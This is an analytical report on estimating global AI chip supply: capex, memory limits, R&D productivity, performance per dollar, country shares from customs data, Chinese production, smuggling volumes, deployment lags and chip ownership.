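In July 2026 TSMC raised its capex budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, according to CNA's *台積電調升今年資本支出到600億至640億美元* (2026). It had spent $40.9 billion in 2025. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC left the budget unchanged in October. TSMC has given no figure for 2027, but Wallstreetcn's report on TSMC's October call cites forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs, $90 billion from UBS and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey.

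The memory makers' spending is harder to relate to AI, because they also supply memory for phones and PCs. Samsung spent 46.3 trillion won in 2024 on its chip division, which includes contract manufacturing as well as memory. In December 2025 Micron planned to spend about $20 billion in the year to August 2026, up from $13.8 billion the year before. SK Hynix expects to spend much more in 2027 than in 2026 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). It plans to bring its M15X factory to full capacity by the end of 2026 (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*).

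Memory output doesn't rise in proportion to investment. SK Hynix's managers told investors that more factories do not equal more supply, because products such as HBM take more resources to make and finer circuits no longer add capacity as easily. They expect the amount of DRAM demand the industry can meet to grow by only about 25% in 2027. Revenue doesn't reliably measure output either. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 328% in a year, but much of that increase came from higher prices.

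Nearly every advanced chip factory needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so ASML's orders are an early sign of factory expansion. ASML (2026) booked €13.2 billion of orders in the last quarter of 2025, including €7.4 billion for EUV, and ended the year with a backlog of €38.8 billion, or 14 months of sales at the 2025 rate. In its July 2026 release, ASML gave no order figure and described order intake only as "extremely strong", so its production plans are now more informative. ASML can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to increase that by 30% for 2027, to about 85. Another 30% in 2028 would bring the number to 110. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that even this would fall short of what customers say they want, and that ASML is looking for ways to expand capacity further.

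A count of machines leaves out the output that chip makers gain by upgrading old ones. ASML took in €3.29 billion from service and upgrades in the third quarter, 28% of its sales.

The industry association SEMI adds up equipment sales across all suppliers. In December 2025 it forecast that these sales would grow 9% in 2026, to $145 billion. That forecast now looks far too low, since ASML expects its sales to rise 35–38%, from €32.7 billion to €44–45 billion.

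### The part that is for AI

TSMC doesn't disclose how much of its capital spending is for AI chips. In 2025 it allocated about 70% to advanced processes, 10–20% to specialty processes, and 10–20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items, according to a call transcript on the financial site Fintool. The advanced factories make both AI chips and phone processors, so an estimator has to choose a rule for dividing the spending between them. Three possible rules give very different estimates of AI's share of the 2026 budget, which has a midpoint of $62 billion.

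| Rule | AI share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips' share of revenue | 33% | $21B |
| AI chips' share of revenue growth | 52% | $32B |
| Everything TSMC calls high-performance computing | 68% | $42B |

The second row assumes, for illustration, that AI chips grew from a quarter of TSMC's revenue to a third while total revenue grew 44%. Its rule is the most sensible of the three, because companies build factories to meet growth in demand. The third rule is too broad, because TSMC's high-performance category also includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers.

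### From a decision to a running chip

In October 2026 TSMC announced that it would build another 3 nm factory in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. Suppose the first wafers start in April 2028 and take four months to process. With Epoch AI's ten-week gap between finished wafer and sale, the first chips would be sold in October 2028. If installation takes three months, the chips would be running in January 2029, about 27 months after the announcement.

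Now suppose that the factory costs $12 billion, can process 25,000 wafers a month, and devotes half of them to GPUs with two large dies each. At the 18 GPUs per wafer estimated earlier for Blackwell, and a packaging yield of 98%, it would supply:

12,500 × 12 × 18 × 0.98 = 2.65 million GPUs a year

That is about 40% of Nvidia's estimated sales for 2026. Half the factory's cost, spread over five years of production, is about $450 per GPU, or roughly 1% of a GB300's price. A fairly small shortfall in factory investment can therefore hold back a large amount of chip revenue.

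Those GPUs need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as the factory's wafers. At 288 gigabytes each, they would need about 780 million gigabytes of HBM a year, nearly as much as all the Blackwells sold in 2025 contained. If there isn't enough memory, TSMC will probably sell the wafers to someone else.

The delay can also be much longer. TSMC announced its second Arizona factory in December 2022 and planned to start production in 2026. It now expects to start in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years after the announcement. But TSMC can add some 3 nm capacity without a new building by converting 5 nm equipment, and an estimate based only on new factories would miss this capacity.

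### What chip companies spend on R&D

The table gives R&D expense for the latest full financial year that ended by January 2026.

| Company | Year ending | R&D | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | January 2026 | $18.5B | 43% |
| Broadcom | November 2025 | $11.0B | 18% |
| AMD | December 2025 | $8.1B | 25% |
| TSMC | December 2025 | NT$246.4B (about $7.9B) | 21% |
| ASML | December 2025 | €4.7B | 9% |

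TSMC spent NT$140.9 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, 20% more than a year earlier, although R&D's share of revenue fell from 6.6% to 5.9%. ASML spent €1.2 billion on R&D in the first quarter (ASML, *Q1 2026 financial results*, 2026) and €1.3 billion in the second (ASML, *Q2 2026 financial results*, 2026), only slightly above its 2025 rate.

R&D expense is mostly engineers' pay, including share awards. It also covers design software, prototype chips and the depreciation of laboratory equipment. It excludes the cost of the factories that make the product, and usually the price of buying another company for its technology.

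Nobody outside these companies can split R&D expense cleanly between products. Nvidia's programming software runs on gaming cards as well as data centre chips, and TSMC's 2 nm process serves both phones and AI. Allocating R&D by revenue share can mislead. AI chips and networking made up about 31% of Broadcom's revenue in fiscal 2025, which would assign them $3.4 billion of its R&D, but much of the company's revenue comes from mature software that may need less research. The table omits the cost of Google's own TPU engineers because Alphabet reports it only as part of its total R&D expense.

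### Turning dollars into research effort

R&D spending can rise simply because engineers cost more. Economists therefore divide it by a wage for skilled workers:

research effort = R&D spending ÷ researchers' wage

TSMC's R&D spending rose 21% in 2025. If its researchers' pay had risen 5%, its research effort would have grown by about 15% (1.21 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.15). Adjusting for consumer prices instead of pay would usually overstate the growth in research effort over long periods, because skilled wages tend to rise faster than prices.

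Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied this method to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They collected data on the R&D spending of chip companies and equipment makers from 1971 to 2014. For companies that also made other products, they used the share of patents related to semiconductors to estimate how much of the R&D spending went to semiconductors. They divided the yearly growth rate of transistor density by the research effort to get research productivity.

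Chip density grew by around 35% a year throughout, but the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 7% a year, halving every ten years. On that trend, the industry has to increase its research effort by about 7% a year just to keep density growing at the same rate.

The companies also worked on power use, new products and software, so the 18-fold rise in research effort may overstate the growth in effort devoted to density. If half the effort in 2014 went to these other goals and none of it did in 1971, the effort devoted to density rose 9-fold, which would still mean a steep decline in research productivity. Rival companies also duplicate each other's work, so some of the extra effort may reflect more competition rather than harder problems.

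Others object to measuring progress in doublings. This measure treats going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 as the same achievement as going from one billion to two billion, so a team that adds a constant number of transistors each year appears to get steadily worse. The objection matters for judging how well researchers are doing, but less for forecasting, because a forecaster needs to know the effort per doubling to predict whether computing power will keep doubling.

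The bigger problem for AI chips is that density is no longer a good measure of progress. TSMC advertises its 2 nm process as about 15% denser than its 3 nm process, which entered production three years earlier. Accelerators improved much faster over the same period because of shorter number formats, larger packages and faster memory.

### Computing power per dollar

Epoch AI measures the result more directly. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it adds up the total processing performance (speed times bit width) of all the AI chips sold and divides it by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars, so the best-selling chips count most. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $32 billion of the $60 billion total on GB300s and only $1.6 billion on Google's TPU v6e.

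Performance per dollar grew 49% a year on the fitted trend, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell replaced Hopper. Comparing just the first and last quarters, instead of fitting a trend, gives about 40% a year.

Part of the gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic. With it, the GB300 offers 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. At 8 bits, the GB300's ratio is about 1.55, slightly worse than the older GB200's 1.76. Using the 8-bit figure for the GB300 would lower the average for the last quarter of 2025 by 18%. Developers who can't use 4-bit numbers have therefore gained less than the headline figure.

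Epoch AI's data can also separate growth due to more spending from growth due to better chips.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | × 3.1 | × 1.6 |
| Performance per dollar | × 1.23 | × 1.91 |
| Total performance sold | × 3.8 | × 3.1 |

In 2024 almost all the growth came from buyers spending more. In 2025 better chips contributed more than the extra money did.

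In-house chips look like good value in this series partly because Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay and Google's at what Google pays its suppliers. The TPU v6e scores 5.88, about two and a half times as much as the GB300. Nvidia's price includes a gross margin of about 75%, which has to cover its R&D. Google's cost includes Broadcom's margin, probably near 60%, but not the salaries of Google's designers. If Nvidia's margin were also 60%, a GB300 would cost about $26,000 and score 3.7, which would remove more than half of the gap.

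Outside buyers pay more for TPUs than Google does. Anthropic paid about $25,000 per TPU v7, probably including racks and networking. At that price, the chip scores 2.4, almost the same as a GB300 processor on its own. The TPU's advantage is therefore much smaller for Google's customers than for Google.

### When capex gave the wrong forecast

If factory spending predicts chip supply two years later, the years after 2022 should have been disappointing for AI.

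| Year | TSMC capex | World spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $36.3B | Not covered |
| 2023 | $30.4B | $39B |
| 2024 | $29.8B | $120B |
| 2025 | $40.9B | $196B |

Spending on AI chips rose 63% in 2025, even though TSMC had cut its capex by 16% in 2023 because demand for phones and PCs was weak. A forecaster who assumed that capex affects growth two years later would have expected slower growth in 2025. ASML's orders were just as misleading. In October 2024 the company reported quarterly bookings of €2.6 billion, less than half of what analysts had expected, and investors took this as a bad sign for the whole industry.

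TSMC's total capital spending was a misleading measure of AI chip supply because AI chips needed little of the capacity it paid for. Even in 2025, they used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers, so TSMC could give AI chip designers capacity that phone makers didn't want. The shortage was in packaging, which shares a small part of TSMC's capital budget with testing and mask-making. TSMC could therefore expand packaging quickly while its total spending fell.

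Capex should be a better guide to AI chip output now that AI chips could take up to half of TSMC's 3 nm wafers, because further growth depends more on new factories. Spending still doesn't translate directly into wafers. TSMC's 2026 budget is about 50% above its 2025 spending, but some of the increase pays for more expensive sites in the United States and for processes that won't enter production until 2028.

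Factory start dates are a better guide to 2027 output than the budget, because a factory approved today would open too late to add to it. TSMC plans to open a new 3 nm factory in Tainan in the first half of that year and its second Arizona factory in the third quarter, and expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity. For 2028, customers' commitments help to show whether the planned expansion will go ahead. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements, usually for five years, with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Because the agreements include deposits, they are stronger evidence than the company's prediction that the shortage will last until 2030, which could help it negotiate higher prices.

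## Locating chips by country: customs records, Chinese production and smuggling

Sales figures don't reliably show where a chip ends up. Nvidia may sell a processor to a server maker in Taiwan, which ships the finished server to a data centre in Texas or Malaysia. Customs records track shipments across borders, so analysts use them to estimate each country's share of the world's AI computing power. The records miss chips that never cross a border, such as those Huawei sells within China, and chips that smugglers don't declare.

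### Product codes for AI hardware

Importers and exporters classify goods with the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of product codes. No code is reserved for AI hardware. Nvidia puts its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerator cards under 8473.30, which covers computer parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, published in February 2026, uses those two codes and 8471.80, which covers other computer units.

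All three codes also include ordinary equipment. World imports under them were about $278 billion in 2022 and $249 billion in 2023, but buyers spent only about $39 billion on AI chips in 2023. Other definitions are broader. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* counts $304 billion of processor and controller imports in 2023 under code 8542.31. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz Trade that AI-related exports were $3.8 trillion in 2025, almost 20 times what buyers spent on AI chips that year.

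Two countries may also file the same shipment under different codes. The Federal Reserve's data for 2024 show this clearly:

| Code | Taiwan's recorded exports to the US | US recorded imports from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $15.9B | $15.9B |
| 8471.80 | $31.8B | $6.7B |
| 8473.30 | $6.8B | $25.0B |
| All three | $54.5B | $47.6B |

Taiwanese exporters apparently use customs code 8471.80 for many goods that US importers file under 8473.30. Taiwanese export and US import figures differ four- or fivefold under either code alone, but the totals for the two codes combined are within 15% of each other.

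Re-exports also inflate world import totals, which count a product every time it enters a country. A board that goes from Taiwan to Mexico for assembly and then to Texas inside a server is counted twice. More than 80% of Mexico's exports under the three codes go to the United States. Hong Kong tops OEC's list of processor importers because it re-exports so many. Bilateral figures can be just as puzzling. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) notes that the United States has a chip trade surplus with South Korea, one of the world's most important chip makers.

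### From import value to computing power

Once an analyst has removed ordinary equipment and re-exports, the conversion is:

computing power = value of AI imports ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip

To convert a country's spending on chips into computing power, an analyst has to know which chips it was buying. A billion dollars buys 333 GB300 racks at $3 million each, which contain 24,000 processors and provide about 61,000 H100e. The same sum buys 82,000 of the H20s that Nvidia made for China, at $12,200 each. Those provide 12,300 H100e, because an H20 has 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed.

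Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to report that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the method relies on companies packaging almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most shipments start there. 何 also reports that the US share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips. If China has 18% of the chips but 10% of the computing power, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

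The Federal Reserve's raw import values give a very different split from Epoch AI's. In the first seven months of 2025, the United States accounted for 40% of world imports under the three codes, and China and Hong Kong together for 25%. Subtracting each country's 2022 average, as a rough allowance for ordinary equipment, raises the US share to 52% and the combined Chinese share to 26%. Re-exports through Hong Kong and Mexico probably explain part of the remaining difference, and weaker Chinese chips explain more. The Federal Reserve's figures measure trade, so they don't contradict Epoch AI's, but they show how much the result depends on the adjustments.

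The same note's tally of known AI supercomputers puts the US share at 69% and China's at 18% in mid-2025, but it is a weak check because the Epoch AI dataset behind it misses most of the world's capacity. China's share is lower when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes just over 5% of the world's AI computing power to Chinese companies, but excludes smuggled chips.

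### Counting Huawei's chips

Huawei doesn't publish its sales of Ascend chips, so estimates of Chinese production rest largely on outside analysts. Their figures for 2025 differ widely:

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | No split | No split | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | Not given | 300,000 | Not given |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
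| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI suggests the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei used many foreign parts in 2025, and a teardown of a 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. So the department's figure could be a fair estimate of what China can make alone, while the higher figures are for what Huawei produced with stockpiled foreign parts.

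Bernstein and SemiAnalysis disagree mainly about the product mix. Bernstein assumes a smaller share of 910Cs, which have more than twice the computing power of 910Bs, so its total is only 13% below SemiAnalysis' in chips but about 30% below it in H100e (390,000 against 560,000). Epoch AI gives more weight to SemiAnalysis' estimate because it is more detailed. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 530,000 H100e in 2025, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000, up from 180,000 in 2024. That interval may be too narrow, since it excludes Bernstein's figure.

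### Deriving Cambricon's sales

Cambricon's annual report is more useful because it gives the number of units the company made and sold. The sales figure covers all its products, so Epoch AI has to subtract the small "edge" chips meant for devices outside data centres.

1. Cambricon made 127,673 units in 2025, 409.84% more than the year before, which implies 25,042 in 2024. Epoch AI treats all of these as Siyuan 590s, the company's main AI chip.
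2. It sold 117,436 units in 2025, up 201.57%, which implies 38,943 in 2024. Subtracting the 25,042 Siyuan 590s leaves 13,901 edge chips.
3. Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each.
4. At the same price, edge revenue of 3.39 million yuan in 2025 implies 7,204 chips.
5. Subtracting those from total sales leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

The first step is questionable because the production figure also covers all products, so treating it as Siyuan 590s alone means assuming that Cambricon sold its edge chips from existing stock. The error is probably small, though. The answer would be 117,000 if edge sales in 2025 had been zero, and 103,000 if they had been twice Epoch AI's estimate. The implied price of 58,760 yuan is also just below the market range of 60,000–80,000 yuan reported that September, which is reasonable if large buyers got discounts.

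Cambricon's chips add little to China's total. Epoch AI uses an 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second, which makes each chip equal to 0.26 H100e and the year's sales about 29,000 H100e. Other sources give a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion. Doubling that for 8-bit arithmetic would raise the estimate for the year's sales to about 38,000 H100e.

### The memory limit in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches the company's own expectation as reported by the Wall Street Journal. It builds the estimate from the memory available for each model:

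| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese firms can supply | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The stockpile of foreign HBM once held more than 10 million stacks, but Epoch AI expects it to run out during 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

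Two reports offer partial checks. The revenue in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* works out at $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips, near Cambricon's average of about $8,500. But Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT, which would leave less than $5,000 for each of the other chips, so either that price or the number of 950DTs may be too high. On the other hand, Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) describes a plan that alone would take half of the year's estimated 950DT output, though DeepSeek may not receive all the chips in 2026.

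Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. These figures use total processing performance, which counts Nvidia's fast 4-bit arithmetic. Measured by 8-bit speed, Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would equal about 15 million H100e if all were GB300s, and Huawei's total would be about 6% of Nvidia's. Some of Nvidia's chips are faster Rubins, so the true percentage is somewhat lower.

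The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers, since 100 times Huawei's 2025 output would be 53 million H100e, more than twice Nvidia's estimated 2026 output. The claim would be plausible if Huawei's starting output were much lower, such as the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips.

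Imports could change China's position faster than domestic production. US officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the chips were recorded as "approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so those chips equal about two thirds of Huawei's expected output for the year. They would appear in import figures that combine China and Hong Kong, but not in figures for the mainland alone.

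### Horinger

Outsiders have measured few large AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers one of the largest, in Inner Mongolia, and estimates that it has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e. To judge whether buildings were running, analysts relied partly on satellite images, in which coloured blurs on the cooling fans indicate that the blades were turning. They also multiplied the planned number of chips by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district.

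Epoch AI estimated that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, but an upward revision to Colossus 2's figure in late November 2026 lowers the ratio to about 5.5%. Horinger has a larger share of Colossus 2's electrical capacity, 14%, because its Ascend chips provide only about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Horinger now has about as much computing power as the world's largest site had in August 2024. That site was Google's Papillion data centre, which Epoch AI put at 80,000 H100e.

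The site is a weak check on Huawei's production because at the end of 2025 it had only 19,000 H100e, less than 3% of the 710,000 that Huawei is thought to have produced in the previous two years. Most of the other Ascends must be in places that nobody has measured publicly.

### Estimating smuggling from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on the market inside China.

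The first estimate starts with public allegations covering about 282,000 H100e, most of which come from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e, unaccounted for.

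We can roughly reproduce the calculation by hand. If 75% of the Supermicro equipment and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, adding 30,000 H100e from smaller cases gives 191,000. Epoch AI reduces the total by about 20% to allow for inaccurate reports, which leaves 153,000. If the public cases represent 25% of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000 H100e. A detection rate of 80% would give 190,000, and a rate of 10% would give 1.5 million. Epoch AI's result for this side is 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone could account for nearly all of that range. Epoch AI based the rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

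The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, but each could sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also allows for chips that buyers import directly. The result is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Averaging the two sides' estimates gives a narrower interval than either one alone. This is reasonable only if their errors are largely independent, but some of the same cases appear in both.

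Other estimates are similar, but they are not all independent. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended their work to 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100e, and Epoch AI used their approach for its second estimate. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after one case, involving Supermicro, became public. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, which is close to Epoch AI's 466,000 and may be the same estimate. C4ADS (2026), a research group, traced chips through six months of government records and trade data and says its count almost certainly understates the true volume.

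### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

Mirror-trade analysis compares one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce such a gap because the restricted chips are legal to sell in China, so the importer can declare them honestly while the exporter has a reason to hide their destination.

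Several innocent explanations are too small to account for the gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but these normally add only a few percent for expensive electronics. Shipments in transit at the end of December can shift sales between years, but have little effect on a two-year total. Differences in product codes could matter more. In the Federal Reserve's data, though, US and Taiwanese records for servers matched almost exactly in 2024 and differed by 44% in the first seven months of 2025. China's figure for Malaysia was more than six times Malaysia's own. Adding up all the computer codes would show whether the missing exports were recorded under a different code.

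Indirect routes are harder to rule out. China records imports by the country where the goods were made, while exporting countries record where they send the goods. If a Malaysian factory sells an ordinary server through Singapore, China may record it as Malaysian although Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore. An analyst could test this by checking whether Singapore and Hong Kong re-exported enough Malaysian servers to account for the gap. The records also don't identify the chips inside the servers, some of which may have contained H20s, which were legal to export until April 2025.

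The gap is therefore suggestive evidence. If all $3.2 billion were smuggled equipment with the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100e, or 27% of Epoch AI's median. It would be wrong to add this to the median, which is already meant to include undetected smuggling, and some of the servers may come from known cases.

### China's total

ChinaTalk estimates how much computing power Chinese companies have by adding four sources:

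| Source | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked from the demand side, estimating the computing power needed to train and run China's models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after finishing. Their agreement is encouraging but partly luck, since ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

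The first three sources add up to 1.8 million H100e in China. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies about 1.9 million, with more smuggled chips and fewer legal and domestic ones. ChinaTalk includes about 160,000 H100e from Chinese designers that Epoch AI's sales data leave out, which roughly accounts for the difference in legal and domestic chips. Either total is about 9% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, close to the 10% from customs records. However, ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei numbers from Epoch AI, so the two totals share much of their data.

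An official Chinese figure provides a more independent check. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s (1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second) at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit.

Smuggling changes where chips are without changing how many exist. In the Supermicro case, Nvidia would have recorded revenue when it sold the GPUs to the server maker, so an estimate based on Nvidia's revenue already includes them. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e to the world's 20 million would count them twice. Revenue labelled as coming from outside China can include chips that are now in China, so an analyst should subtract smuggled chips from the countries or companies that appeared to buy them and add them to China's total.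 Smuggled chips can also resell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, so dividing their resale value by Nvidia's price would overstate their number by 50–100%.

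## From chips sold to chips in use, and who uses them

A count of chips sold includes some that are still in warehouses and others that have failed or that their owners have switched off. The working total is:

operating H100e = H100e sold up to one deployment lag earlier − H100e failed or retired

### Deployment lag

Companies had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If every chip takes one quarter to go into service, the roughly 16 million sold by the end of September were operating at the end of the year. If every chip takes two quarters, only the 12 million sold by the end of June were operating.

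The best evidence on the lag between sale and use comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. In May 2025 it disclosed that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it. By late 2025 it was doing so "within weeks". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters. The upper end is longer than CoreWeave's times because Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker receives the chips, before the servers are assembled.

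The lag also varies with the hardware. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025, after cloud companies had received the servers. Industry-wide delays should eventually reduce chip sales, because buyers won't keep paying for chips they can't install.

Applying one typical lag to every chip underestimates the number in use when sales are growing. Suppose cumulative sales triple in a year to 20 million H100e, and a third of chips go into service immediately while the rest wait a full year. The number in use is then a third of the 20 million plus two thirds of the 6.7 million sold by a year earlier, or 11.1 million. Applying the typical lag of one year to every chip would give only 6.7 million.

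### How long chips last

When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the GPUs and their memory caused roughly half of the 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days. At this rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault each year if each fault affected a different chip. Permanent losses are probably much lower, since operators can repair or reset many faulty machines.

Companies and investors disagree more about when working chips stop being worth running. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that hyperscalers were overstating their profits by writing off servers over too many years, given that Nvidia's product cycle is only two to three years. Amazon had already cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, but Meta had lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years.

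The rental market so far supports the longer estimates of chip life. SemiAnalysis describes five-year cloud contracts as typical, and Epoch AI reports that GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, where most of the chips are Hoppers. Owners have little reason to scrap chips that still earn rent. The best argument for a shorter life is scarce power. Colossus 2 gets about 60% more H100e per megawatt than Colossus 1 did in early 2025, so an owner who can't get more electricity may gain by replacing old chips early.

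The dispute hardly affects the total for the end of 2025, because most of the chips were new. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled that year and that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024, which leaves 1.8 million H100e from before 2024. Even if every chip lasted only two years, retirements would have removed just 9% of the stock. But if sales stopped growing, the stock would settle at annual sales multiplied by the chips' life, so a three-year life would give half the stock of a six-year one.

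### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing each designer's sales among the buyers. In-house chips are the easiest to assign, because Google and Amazon kept nearly all of theirs through 2025. For Nvidia and AMD chips, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates, company accounts, capital spending and its own data centre research. For example, it estimated that AMD's AI chips totalled 544,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and that Meta had 40% of them, or about 220,000. Meta's share could plausibly have been anywhere from 30% to 56%, so the estimate for one owner can be much less certain than the total.

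The five hyperscalers' 71% share at the end of 2025 is also approximate. Epoch AI has elsewhere put it at about two thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100e, nearly 4 million of them in TPUs. Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the world's chips to "Other", its category for buyers it hasn't identified individually.

Owners often rent their chips to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they used in 2025. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

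### From OpenAI's gigawatts to its chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total capacity over several years. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after allowing for the deployment lag.

By the end of 2025 this gives about 148 Hoppers for every 100 Blackwells, ignoring a few older chips. Including servers and other computing equipment, a Hopper draws 1,453 W and a Blackwell 2,090 W. Together, the 248 chips draw 424 kW and provide 401 H100e, 148 from the Hoppers and 253 from the Blackwells. That is 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.8 million H100e for 1,900 MW.

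Epoch AI's full simulation gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Some of that range comes from uncertainty about the chip mix, because 1.9 GW would power 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were Hoppers and 2.3 million if all were Blackwells. The simulation also includes a 10% chance that OpenAI's figure was for facility power, which would leave less for computing.

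OpenAI's cloud bill provides a check. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, it had reached a rate of about $24.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. At an assumed $1.70 per H100e-hour, and with 8,760 hours in a year:

$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760) = 1.64 million H100e

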